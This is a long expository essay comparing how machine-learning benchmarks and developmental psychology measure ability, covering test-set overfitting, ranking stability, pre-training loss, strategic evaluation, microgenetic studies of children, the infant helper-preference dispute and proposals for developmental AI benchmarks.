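Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It splits each test, usually at random, into a public part that sets the leaderboard during the contest and a private part that decides the winner, so the two parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 of these competitions and found little overfitting, even though one had received more than 35,000 entries. In the four largest contests scored by accuracy, the public and private scores of the top tenth of entries differed by at most about one percentage point.

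Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger average gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the data randomly. Three others had very small test sets, and one used brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. They found signs of mild overfitting, since the best entries had gaps too large to be explained by chance more often than teams' first entries did. But the gaps were usually too small to matter.

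Researchers have proposed several explanations for why reusing a test set does much less harm in practice than theory predicts. Competitors normally submit ideas they expect to work, not random answers. They also borrow from one another, so their models make many of the same mistakes. If two models differ in correctness on only 500 of 10,000 items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.22 percentage points. For two models that are each 80% accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated, it would be about 0.57. A test can therefore measure the gap between similar models more precisely than it can measure either model's accuracy.

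In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt, who worked on both the Kaggle study and the research on training on the test task, thinks their main scientific product is rankings, because rankings, unlike scores, hold up on new data. When researchers trained the best-known ImageNet methods from scratch on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, the methods ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

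The best ImageNet model's drop on one version of the accuracy measure was equivalent to about five years of progress. A drop like this is acceptable to people who want to choose between two methods, but it is a bigger problem for someone who needs to know whether a model is good enough to read medical scans.

### Do rankings hold for language models?

ImageNet contestants all trained on the same images, but language model developers choose their own training data, and some prepare their models much more for a given test than others do. Hardt regards this as a serious threat to rankings, and studies from 2025 and 2026 partly support his view.

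*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the nearest equivalent of the ImageNet experiment, reworded the questions in six benchmarks. The models' scores changed, but their ranking stayed largely the same. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better with the original wording, as expected if those questions had leaked, but the trend was not statistically significant. Rewording is a less demanding test than writing new questions because a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the question.

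Rankings are less stable across tests that are merely related. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on GSM8K with rankings on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, and found that they disagreed considerably. The two rankings agreed much better after the researchers familiarized every model with the type of task through a round of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to shape a model's answers. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed both before and after this training. The order of language models therefore seems to survive small changes to a test, but moving to a related test can change it unless the models are equally prepared, whereas ImageNet rankings carried over to much more distant data.

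*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) makes a harsher criticism. It describes an experiment in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was deliberately overfitted to public test data. The model scored well on parts of HELM Lite, a collection of language benchmarks, without gaining any real general ability. Like the random-answer trick, this shows what a cheat could achieve if nobody checked, but not how far ordinary developers go.

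Hardt raises another problem, unrelated to cheating. Developers now compare models on many tasks at once, which requires combining the results. Suppose model A comes first and B second on two tasks, while B comes first and A second on a third. A has the better average rank. Now add two weak models that finish below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B now has the better average rank even though neither model has changed.

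### A score that every developer tries to lower

Pre-training offers the defenders a different kind of example. The training algorithm directly minimises a score called the loss, which for N tokens (words or pieces of words) is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

Each term is the token's surprisal, so the loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. A model can lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, so developers also measure the loss on held-out text. There, giving a token a higher probability than is warranted raises the average loss. If a token follows 70% of the time and the model gives it 70%, its average loss for that yes-or-no prediction is 0.61. If the model gives it 90%, the average loss rises to 0.76.

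Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers use this number, which he calls log-perplexity, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

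Abilities have improved as the loss has fallen. Yang (2026), describing Pachocki's post in the Chinese outlet DoNews, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. At about 0.76, models began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. The loss remained a useful indicator of ability even though OpenAI was working to lower it the whole time. This is probably because a model can't easily lower its loss on varied, unseen code without getting better at predicting code.

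The correspondence is suggestive, but it comes from one company's models over a few years in which nearly everything about them improved. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss does not translate directly into performance on real tasks. Part of the loss is also irreducible, because no model can predict every token, and nobody knows how large that part is. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half.

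Comparing models from different companies is harder still. David Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The same total surprisal divided among more tokens gives a lower average. If a passage has a total surprisal of 99, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.99, while one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.76. That difference is as large as the whole improvement since GPT-3.5, even though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this particular problem.

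The loss also misses whatever developers add after pre-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same pre-training loss have still improved about half as fast, on Epoch's index of abilities, as the best open-weight models overall. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on the loss, but such limits would give them a reason to put more effort into progress that the loss doesn't measure. So although the loss has remained useful through years of developers minimising it, it might work less well as a cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among others, which seems about right.

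### What the test leaves out

Aiming at a score does little harm if the test covers what matters, competitors can't study the answers, and the score is close to what people want. Koretz's teacher, who wants her class to learn this week's words, easily meets the first and last conditions. CASP nearly meets all three, because competitors predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published, and biologists want accurate structures. Donoho's example of Benchopt is similar, because it ranks optimisation algorithms by speed and accuracy, which are what users want from them.

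General-purpose AI models are much harder to cover with a test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can have an incentive to specialise in the test even if no test questions leak. It analyses a game in which an evaluator announces how it will score models and a developer then decides what to build. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society.

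In a simplified version, a developer divides a fixed capacity between two skills, a and b, with a² + b² = 1, and society values them equally. If the published test covers only the first skill, the developer's best choice is a = 1 and b = 0. That model gets a perfect score on the test but averages 0.5 across both skills. A balanced model, with a and b both about 0.71, would score lower on the test but average about 0.71. New questions about the first skill would not change the developer's choice.

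Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result when it leaves out part of what matters. The proof constructs an important task that the set omits and that requires a different model. It doesn't show how often real benchmarks omit such a task, and it depends on skills competing for capacity. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at law, an incomplete test does less damage. The earlier finding that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering suggests that models' skills can at least develop unevenly.

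Their remedy is to keep the test secret and draw its tasks at random. A developer who thinks either skill is equally likely to come up will build the balanced model. This can work even if the evaluator has no test of the second skill, as long as the developer doesn't know that. The incentive then depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows, so it weakens as the developer learns what the evaluator tests.

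Repeated testing reveals more of the evaluator's tasks. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from a universe of F tasks, the bound on the resulting harm grows in proportion to kt / (kt + F). With 400 tasks, this fraction after ten rounds is 17% if the evaluator draws 8 per round and 44% if it draws 32. Drawing fewer tasks keeps more of them secret but makes scores noisier, since the variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/k. In simulations based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the harm kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its blind spots, but rose and then fell when the evaluator steadily added what it had missed. The harm was worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

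Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind helps against memorisation. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) takes this approach by reissuing its test in new editions. But if the tasks stay the same, new questions may not prevent training on the test task.

Another approach is to keep adding examples that the current best models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. Keeping a test private also gives up some of the openness that Donoho credits for the method's success, because outsiders can't inspect the test for wrong answers or check that the evaluator treated every company fairly. Broad tests are also slow to update. HELM, the larger project behind HELM Lite, added only about 20 benchmarks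 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

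## How do developmental psychologists measure abilities that change?

Most studies of children, like benchmarks, compare learners at a single moment. Developmental research still favours group averages and short snapshots, according to Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*. Psychologists can follow change more closely, but doing so costs more, and repeated testing can itself change the child.

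### Comparing ages or following children

The quickest way to study development is cross-sectional: researchers test children of several ages once each and compare the average scores at each age. They can test six-year-olds and ten-year-olds in the same week. But the two groups may differ in more than age. For example, the older children may have learned to read from a different curriculum.

Averages also hide how individual children change. Suppose every child discovers a memory trick at some age between 8 and 12, and their score jumps from 0 to 100. If the discoveries are spread evenly over those four years, the average will rise by 25 points a year, even though no child improved gradually.

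Flynn, Pine and Lewis (2006), in *The microgenetic method*, describe a study in which Schlagmüller and Schneider asked children aged 8 to 12 to memorise 20 picture cards in each of nine sessions over 11 weeks. The cards came from categories such as animals and fruits, and sorting them by category makes them easier to remember. Within the 11 weeks, children jumped from random arrangements to nearly perfect sorting. Psychologists had assumed that children get better at sorting gradually as they grow older.

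A longitudinal study tests the same children repeatedly, so it can show who changed and roughly when, but it is slow and expensive. Frank and colleagues mention an American study of adolescents that will probably run for more than 15 years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Families also drop out, and if struggling children leave more often than others, the average score of those who remain will rise even if nobody improves. LEVANTE is an attempt to spread the cost among research teams around the world, who will give children the same hour or so of tests in each of three years.

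Three yearly visits are still too few to show the shape of a change. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) started with daily records of 32 motor skills from infants' first 18 months, then deleted observations to see what a researcher who visited less often would have concluded. Gaps of more than a week badly distorted the trajectories. Over several weeks, one infant switched 21 times between being able and unable to stand alone. With monthly visits, the same record looked like a single change from not standing to standing, and it gave the wrong age for when standing began.

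Infrequent visits can make a skill that researchers record as present or absent seem to arrive in one step when it really came and went. They can also hide the steps in which a quantity such as height increases. Growth charts show children's height rising smoothly because doctors and researchers usually measure it months apart, but daily measurements show infants growing by as much as 1.65 cm in a day and then not at all for days or weeks.

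### Watching a skill while it changes

Psychologists use the microgenetic method to observe a change in ability as it happens. Robert Siegler and Kevin Crowley's *The microgenetic method* (1991) gives it three defining features. Researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change, make frequent observations relative to how fast the skill is changing, and analyse the results trial by trial to work out what produced the change.

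Siegler had already shown what averages can hide. For about 15 years, most psychologists had believed that children in the first two years of school add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. To solve 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". If children always did this, their solution times would rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America had found that they did.

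Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, reports the same straight line in averaged times. But he also asked the children how they solved each problem, and they described five different strategies, such as counting from one or remembering the answer. Most children used at least three. The children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

Children might misremember what they did, so Siegler checked their reports against their solution times. On trials where a child reported counting up from the larger number, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times. On the other trials, it never explained as much as 40%. The accepted theory fit the averages well but was wrong about most of the trials.

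The children's choices among strategies also made sense. On 9 + 1, counting up from nine takes one count instead of ten, and young children often did this. On 5 + 5, counting up takes five counts instead of ten, but starting from five is harder for a young child than starting from one, so counting up helps less. Children more often counted from one on that problem.

Siegler and Eric Jenkins then tried to observe the discovery as it happened. They found nine children aged four and five who showed no sign of knowing how to count up from the larger number, and gave them seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine discovered the strategy, some in the first five sessions and others after the 25th. A few did not realise they had done anything new, and told the researchers they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

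The researchers also introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one. Within two sessions, the share of counting trials on which children used the new strategy rose from 15% to 65%, and they kept using it when ordinary problems returned. Comparing only the first and last sessions would have missed both this effect and the long period in which children knew the better strategy but often didn't use it.

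Siegler came to describe development as overlapping waves, in which each strategy becomes more common and then gives way to others. The older picture was a staircase, which textbooks often use to illustrate the four stages proposed by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Using several strategies may be a sign that a child is ready to learn. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports research in which the children who learned best tended to express several strategies, in words and in gestures.

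Dense observation sometimes supports the results of cross-sectional studies, which require fewer observations of each child. In *What leads children to adopt new strategies?* (2006), five-year-olds learned about class inclusion, the idea that a bunch of roses and tulips contains more flowers than roses. Many followed the path that earlier cross-sectional studies had predicted, and few slipped back once they had worked out how to solve the problems.

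We also can't infer from the order of the steps whether one step causes the next. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* followed young children for three years and found that they usually adopt finger-counting strategies in a particular order. To show that an earlier strategy leads to a later one, researchers would have to teach children the earlier one and see whether they then adopt the later one sooner. One psychologist tried this with 17 children, and the results were inconclusive.

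### Abilities that a test fails to detect

Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability a person has, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of reasoning because she forgot the question or misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. Remembering the question and understanding the experimenter are task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Piaget knew that a child often shows an ability in some circumstances and not in others, but he still gave fairly late ages for when children develop several kinds of reasoning.

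Transitive inference means working out that A is longer than C from the facts that A is longer than B and B is longer than C. Piaget thought that children could not do this until they were about seven. In 1971, Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso suggested that younger children might fail because they forget the two facts. Using five coloured rods, they taught children which was longer in each neighbouring pair until the children remembered all four comparisons. They then asked about pairs the children had not compared.

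The important question was about the second and fourth rods. Each had been the longer rod in one training pair and the shorter in another, so a child could not answer by remembering one of them as "the long one". Four-year-olds answered correctly 78% of the time, five-year-olds 88% and six-year-olds 92%, when guessing would have given 50%.

Bryant and Trabasso had good evidence that poor memory explained many of children's earlier failures on these tests. Their critics replied that so much practice might have led children to picture the rods in a row and read the answer off it without making an inference. So a psychologist who removes one demand from a test may also change which ability it measures. The age at which children become capable of transitive inference also depends partly on what we count as an inference.

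### Testing, teaching and testing again

Another way to address this problem is to give children help and measure how they use it. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky imagined two ten-year-olds who can both solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old. With hints from an adult, the first can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, but the second can solve only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help the zone of proximal development. It is four years for the first child and one for the second, although both would get the same score on an ordinary test.

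In dynamic assessment, an examiner tests a child, teaches her something relevant and tests her again. The examiner might report her gain, her second score or the number of hints she needed. The choice matters because a child who starts with 9 out of 10 can gain only one point, however quickly she learns. Counting hints on new problems avoids this ceiling, but the counts are comparable only if the examiner gives every child the same hints in the same order.

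The evidence that dynamic assessment predicts later achievement better than a single test is mixed. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies in 2008 and found that dynamic assessment predicted achievement better for pupils with disabilities than for other pupils. It also predicted better when the examiner gave feedback that did not depend on the child's answers. A likely reason is that scores are hard to compare when each child has received different help. This finding is a slight problem for Vygotsky's followers, who usually want the help to fit the child.

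Flynn and colleagues describe a balance experiment that shows why a starting score can be a poor guide to who will learn. Karen Pine and David Messer tested children on problems they could not solve, then had an adult solve similar ones in front of them. Some children only watched, while others also tried to explain what the adult was doing. On the second test, 50% of the children who only watched did not improve, compared with 30% of those who also tried to explain.

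Pine and other colleagues later examined the children's gestures during the first test. About a third of the children had talked about one part of the problem while gesturing about another. Among those who had only watched, the children who improved were more likely to have shown this mismatch, even though they had started out no better or worse at the task. The gestures therefore contained information about readiness to learn that the first score did not. The researchers found this pattern by reanalysing existing data, so it would be more convincing if it also predicted improvement in new children.

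### The same score by different routes

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that a normal score can hide abnormal development. Her best-known example was Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition. People with it often score in the normal range on tests of recognising faces, and some researchers took this to mean that the ability had developed normally. Karmiloff-Smith thought that they relied more than other people do on individual features, such as the eyes or mouth, and less on how the features are arranged. Other researchers have disputed how large this difference is. If she was right, a trajectory of face-recognition scores would not reveal the difference either, and psychologists would need another task on which the two ways of recognising faces give different results.

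Karmiloff-Smith also warned against assuming that adults' strengths and weaknesses were there from the start. Adults with Williams syndrome usually have much better vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but are worse with numbers. In a 1999 study, she and her colleagues found that toddlers with the two conditions had similar vocabularies, and that only the toddlers with Williams syndrome noticed when a display changed from two objects to three.

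Typical children also develop along different paths. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes research in which five-year-olds used eight strategies for simple addition, and the strategy used most often varied from child to child.

The traditional way to study a developmental condition is to compare children who have it with two matched groups, typical children of the same age and younger typical children who get the same raw score on an intelligence test (the same "mental age"). *Verbal Working Memory Processes in Students With Mild and Borderline Intellectual Disabilities* explains how researchers usually interpret the results. If the children with the condition do worse than the same-age group but as well as the younger group, researchers infer a delay. If they do worse than both groups, researchers infer that the ability is developing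 differently.

In 2009, Michael Thomas, Karmiloff-Smith and others proposed comparing whole trajectories instead. The simplest version fits a straight line to each group:

score = a + b × (age − youngest age tested).

Here a is the score at the youngest age and b is the gain per year. *Mind the gap*, a study of young people with sickle cell disease, calls the difference between two groups' values of a the "delay at onset". It compares the groups' rates of development using the ratio of their values of b. Researchers subtract the youngest age because a would otherwise be an estimate of the score at age zero, when nobody was tested.

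Suppose that typical children and two clinical groups have these average scores:

| | Age 5 | Age 7 | Age 9 | Delay at onset | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical children | 20 | 40 | 60 | – | – |
| Group X | 10 | 30 | 50 | 10 points | 1 |
| Group Y | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 |

At age seven, groups X and Y have the same score, a year behind typical children. X started late and stays a year behind, while Y started on time and falls further behind each year. A school that tested only seven-year-olds would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

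Researchers can also plot a skill against a measure other than age. *Developmental Trajectories for Children With Dyslexia and Low IQ Poor Readers* plots each skill against age and then against reading age. If poor readers are behind for their age but not for their reading age, their weakness in the skill may result from having read less. *The Perfect Match!*, a tutorial on comparing groups, adds that researchers who compare trajectories can often include children with a wider range of abilities.

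The method has its own weaknesses. A straight line describes a skill badly if children improve quickly and then level off, and the slope then depends on which ages the researchers tested. Comparing slopes also assumes that a ten-point difference represents the same difference in ability at every age. The lines often come from cross-sectional data, so they join scores from different children. *The Down Syndrome Profile Emerges Gradually Across Early Development* addresses this last problem. It uses cross-sectional lines to predict how individual children will change, then follows children to test the predictions.

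### Do infants prefer helpers?

When a learner cannot explain what it is doing, researchers have to rule out other explanations of its behaviour one at a time. A long dispute about infants is an example. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom had infants watch wooden shapes with googly eyes. A round "climber" tried to get up a hill and failed. In one scene, a helper pushed it to the top, and in another, a hinderer pushed it down. Once the infants began to lose interest, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

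To test whether infants just like things that push upwards, Hamlin and her colleagues replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself, and the preference disappeared. They suggested that humans may be able to judge others by their social behaviour without learning to.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber in the videos bounced up and down when it reached the top. Infants may have chosen the helper because they enjoyed the bouncing. The researchers made new versions for three groups of 16 ten-month-olds. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom, 12 chose the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, the group split evenly.

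With only 16 infants, a 12–4 split is weak evidence. It passed the usual threshold for significance because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only splits in the direction they had predicted. A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The contrast between the first two groups is more convincing, since a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

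Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that Scarf's videos had made the climber's goal unclear. The climber's pupils pointed up the hill in the original videos but were loose in Scarf's, so it often seemed to be looking down. Hamlin showed new infants both laboratories' videos, including Scarf's version in which the climber bounced at the top. She then made two more videos to separate the explanations, one in which the climber looked uphill and never bounced, and another in which it bounced but its gaze had no fixed direction.

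Infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced. Hamlin's experiments were good evidence against the bouncing explanation, but Hamlin was also the first author of the original study. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin and found no preference (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020). Then 37 laboratories on five continents ran the same experiment with infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and also found no preference (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025).

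| Study | What the climber did | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounced at the top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounced at the bottom | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | Bounced at both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, 2007 videos | Looked uphill and bounced | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, Scarf's videos | Bounced, loose pupils | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin, new videos | Looked uphill, no bounce | 19 of 25 |
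| Hamlin, new videos | Bounced, undirected gaze | 12 of 25 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | New animated videos | 16 of 32 |
| *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* | Standard procedure in 37 laboratories | 49.3% |

If about half of the 567 infants in the large study saw the helping and hindering scenes, the standard error of the 49.3% figure is about 3 percentage points. A preference as strong as the original one is therefore very unlikely with this procedure, but a much weaker preference, or one that develops later, is still possible.

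Hamlin's group has since found a preference for helpers by measuring where infants look. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a scene about a lost ball and recorded infants' looking during a video call. The infants looked more at a consistent helper than at a consistent hinderer. Looking demands less of an infant than reaching, so it may reveal an ability that reaching tests miss. But a long look is harder to interpret, because infants may look at what puzzles them as well as at what they like. Woo and colleagues also point to meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpful characters even after including failed replications. Such averages can be too high if laboratories publish their successes more readily than their failures.

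In 2007, researchers could reasonably say that infants can judge others by the age of six months. The evidence for that age now looks much weaker, although nobody has shown that infants lack the ability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the dispute in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as an example of the control experiments she would like AI researchers to run.

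### Small samples, practice and disputed stages

Close observation usually means observing few children. Seven of the nine children in Siegler and Jenkins's study made the discovery, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%, so the study is much better evidence about how discovery can happen than about how often it does. Conclusions drawn from a small sample can still turn out to be right. Roger Brown based his influential account of early grammar on three children. *Multiphase Structured Latent Curve Models for Count Response Data* reanalyses the growth of early grammar in a larger sample and supports his observations about when children's use of the word "in" changes pace.

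Infant studies also lose many participants. The 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants and left out 451, or 44%. Hamlin left out 53 of 151 in the 2015 experiments, often because an infant became too fussy. The infants who remain may be calmer or more attentive than most, which matters if those traits affect the ability being studied.

Repeated testing can also change children's scores. The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study solved about 200 addition problems, far more than most four-year-olds meet in a few weeks, so the test also gave them practice. Flynn and colleagues recommend control groups to estimate how much of the improvement comes from the testing. Boredom can lower a child's scores while her ability stays the same. Critics also object that the method doesn't clearly separate learning a particular task from developing more generally. Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method*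 mentions this objection, but describes the changes observed in microgenetic studies as comparable to those observed over longer periods in longitudinal studies.

Even with good data, psychologists disagree about whether development happens in stages. Many textbooks describe a "vocabulary spurt" at about 18 months, when a child who knows around 50 words suddenly starts learning them much faster. Several theories attributed this to a major change in how children think or use language. Adolph and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis by Jennifer Ganger and Michael Brent, who compared two curves for each child's vocabulary. One switched from a slow rate to a fast one, as a spurt would, and the other accelerated steadily. The steadily accelerating curve fitted better for most children, so their vocabulary growth showed no sudden change for those theories to explain.

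## What have researchers proposed for machines?

Alan Turing suggested judging machines by how well they learn, at a time when almost no machines could. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, "see how well it learns", and then try another to find out whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

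The experimenter in Turing's scheme would select for learning ability by keeping the machines that learned well. But Turing didn't name a fixed set of lessons that somebody could build a machine to pass. Later researchers have been more specific about the comparison they want. Some would compare machines with developing children, some would compare how fast machines and people learn, and some would compare a machine with the same machine at an earlier time.

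### Matching the course of child development

Researchers in developmental robotics build robots that learn somewhat as infants do, partly to understand infants. In *Benchmarking in Developmental Robotics*, Guerin and Rat-Fischer (2020) pointed out that the field had no standard way of comparing its robots. They proposed comparing the robots with what human infants can do at various ages, and hoped the same tasks would also give the field "incremental targets".

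Other researchers have since turned infant milestones into a contest, *BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025). It provides a simulated infant body, which can represent any age up to 24 months, and more than 30 behaviours for it to learn. The first competition was about self-touch and hand regard (looking at one's own hands), two behaviours that accompany an infant's developing sense of self. A competitor could produce self-touch by rewarding the program whenever a hand touched the body, but the reward would then be enough to explain the behaviour, making it poor evidence of anything like a sense of self. Self-touch is more informative in infants because nobody trains them to do it.

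Infant benchmarks also don't necessarily show how a robot's abilities develop. An engineer could train one robot on the tasks for six-month-olds and another on the tasks for one-year-olds, and report both results. To describe development, researchers would have to follow one robot through a single history of learning and note when it first passed each task. The robot may not get far up the age scale. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, which proposes building AI that develops as children do, acknowledged in 2024 that existing systems of this kind had not surpassed the abilities of children too young to toddle.

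*Developmental Machine Learning*, by Rehg, Oudeyer and colleagues, describes a benchmark that would take into account both the order in which a system learns things and the mistakes it makes. A working group designed it at a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Competitors would build a system that learns to speak, and the contest would have three rounds.

In the first round, competitors would get a simulated vocal tract, a program that models the muscles and physics of the mouth and throat and turns movements into sound. They would train a controller to move the muscles so that it imitated speech it received as input. The organisers would then test it on English words and made-up words. A controller that had only memorised the movements for each English word would have nothing stored for a made-up word such as "blick". Control is difficult because the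 effect of moving one muscle depends on what the rest of the tract is doing, and a small change in movement can greatly change the sound.

In the second round, a single model would have to operate several vocal tracts, which might represent different babies or one baby at different stages of growth. This would test whether the model can adapt to a new mouth, as children must while their mouths grow.

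The third round would compare the model's development with children's. Competitors would train their models on realistic recordings of what children hear, and the organisers would check whether the models went through similar phases. They might look for errors such as "wabbit" for "rabbit", and for babbling that appeared before words and in the usual order. A model that spoke perfectly from the first day would do well in the first round but badly in the third.

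The first two rounds set ordinary targets. In the third, a model that says "wabbit" gives some evidence that it learns to speak as children do, but only if competitors were simply trying to build a good learner and didn't adjust the model to produce the error. The organisers could guard against such adjustments by judging models partly on types of error they hadn't announced. The working group left Dagstuhl intending to build the synthesiser, collect the data and run the contest, so its proposal has no results yet.

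Another Dagstuhl group, which included the psychologist Michael Frank of the LEVANTE project, proposed a contest in predicting children's behaviour from moment to moment. A model would get ten seconds of video from an infant's head camera, along with the caregiver's speech, and predict where the infant would look over the next two seconds or what the caregiver would say. The contest would compare models with children but not with children's development, because a model could become very good at predicting a one-year-old's gaze without learning the way one-year-olds do.

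### Learning as fast as people

Emmanuel Dupoux, who was in the speech group at Dagstuhl, has since co-written a broader proposal based mainly on the speed of learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the order of training, and must step in again when the model meets conditions it can't handle. Children do much of this themselves by deciding what to watch, what to try and when to copy somebody else.

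An agent can pick things up during a single run, and if we count this as learning, "essentially nothing" is too strong. Dupoux and colleagues mention recent methods that let models adapt while they work, but regard them as minor variations on a rigid system. They also cite suggestions that enlarging language models was bringing diminishing returns, but OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which is evidence against this. Their main criticism doesn't depend on diminishing returns, because a larger model trained in the usual way would still rely on engineers to organise its learning.

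Researchers have proposed building a learner with three parts. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they become better at hearing the sounds of their own language. System B learns by acting and noticing the results, as infants do when they learn to walk. System M controls which of the other two learns, and from what.

Dupoux and colleagues write that task-specific benchmarks lose their diagnostic value as agents become more general. They offer no data for this, but their account of how engineers train models suggests a reason. Suppose two agents both score 90% on a test of repairing software. One learned from its own experience, while the other depended on engineers who spent months choosing suitable examples. The first will probably do better at an unfamiliar kind of work for which nobody has prepared examples. Engineers would also learn little from a low score about what to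 fix, because the agent might have misread the program, chosen a bad repair or kept trying an approach that was clearly failing.

Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose two kinds of test, with names borrowed from software engineering. Unit tests check each component separately, and integration tests check how well the components work together. The researchers list the abilities that unit tests should cover but don't specify any tasks, so the examples below are invented.

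| Component | Ability to test | Possible task |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Generalising from a small amount of observation | Recognising a new animal from any angle after three pictures |
| System B | Adapting to a task after a few attempts, with rare rewards | Learning a maze that gives a reward only at the exit |
| System M | Switching between ways of learning when conditions change | Ceasing to copy a demonstrator once the rules of a game have changed |

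The components may be hard to test separately because they depend on one another. For example, System B can learn to act much faster if System A already supplies a useful description of the scene, so a poor result in the maze might be caused by System A. Testers could instead fix two components and vary the third, but the result might depend on which versions of the other two they chose.

The integration tests are more concrete. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting how many attempts a person and a machine each need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure a machine needs to learn a language as well as a child. Psychologists call the first kind of count trials to criterion. If p(n) is a learner's performance on attempt n and c is the required level, the count is

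N = the smallest n for which p(n) ≥ c.

If a person needs 20 games to reach a certain score and an agent needs 400, the agent is 20 times slower at reaching that score. But the agent might reach a higher score in fewer games than the person, because the person might get stuck while the agent kept improving. Testers would therefore do better to report how many games each needs to reach several different scores than to choose one score.

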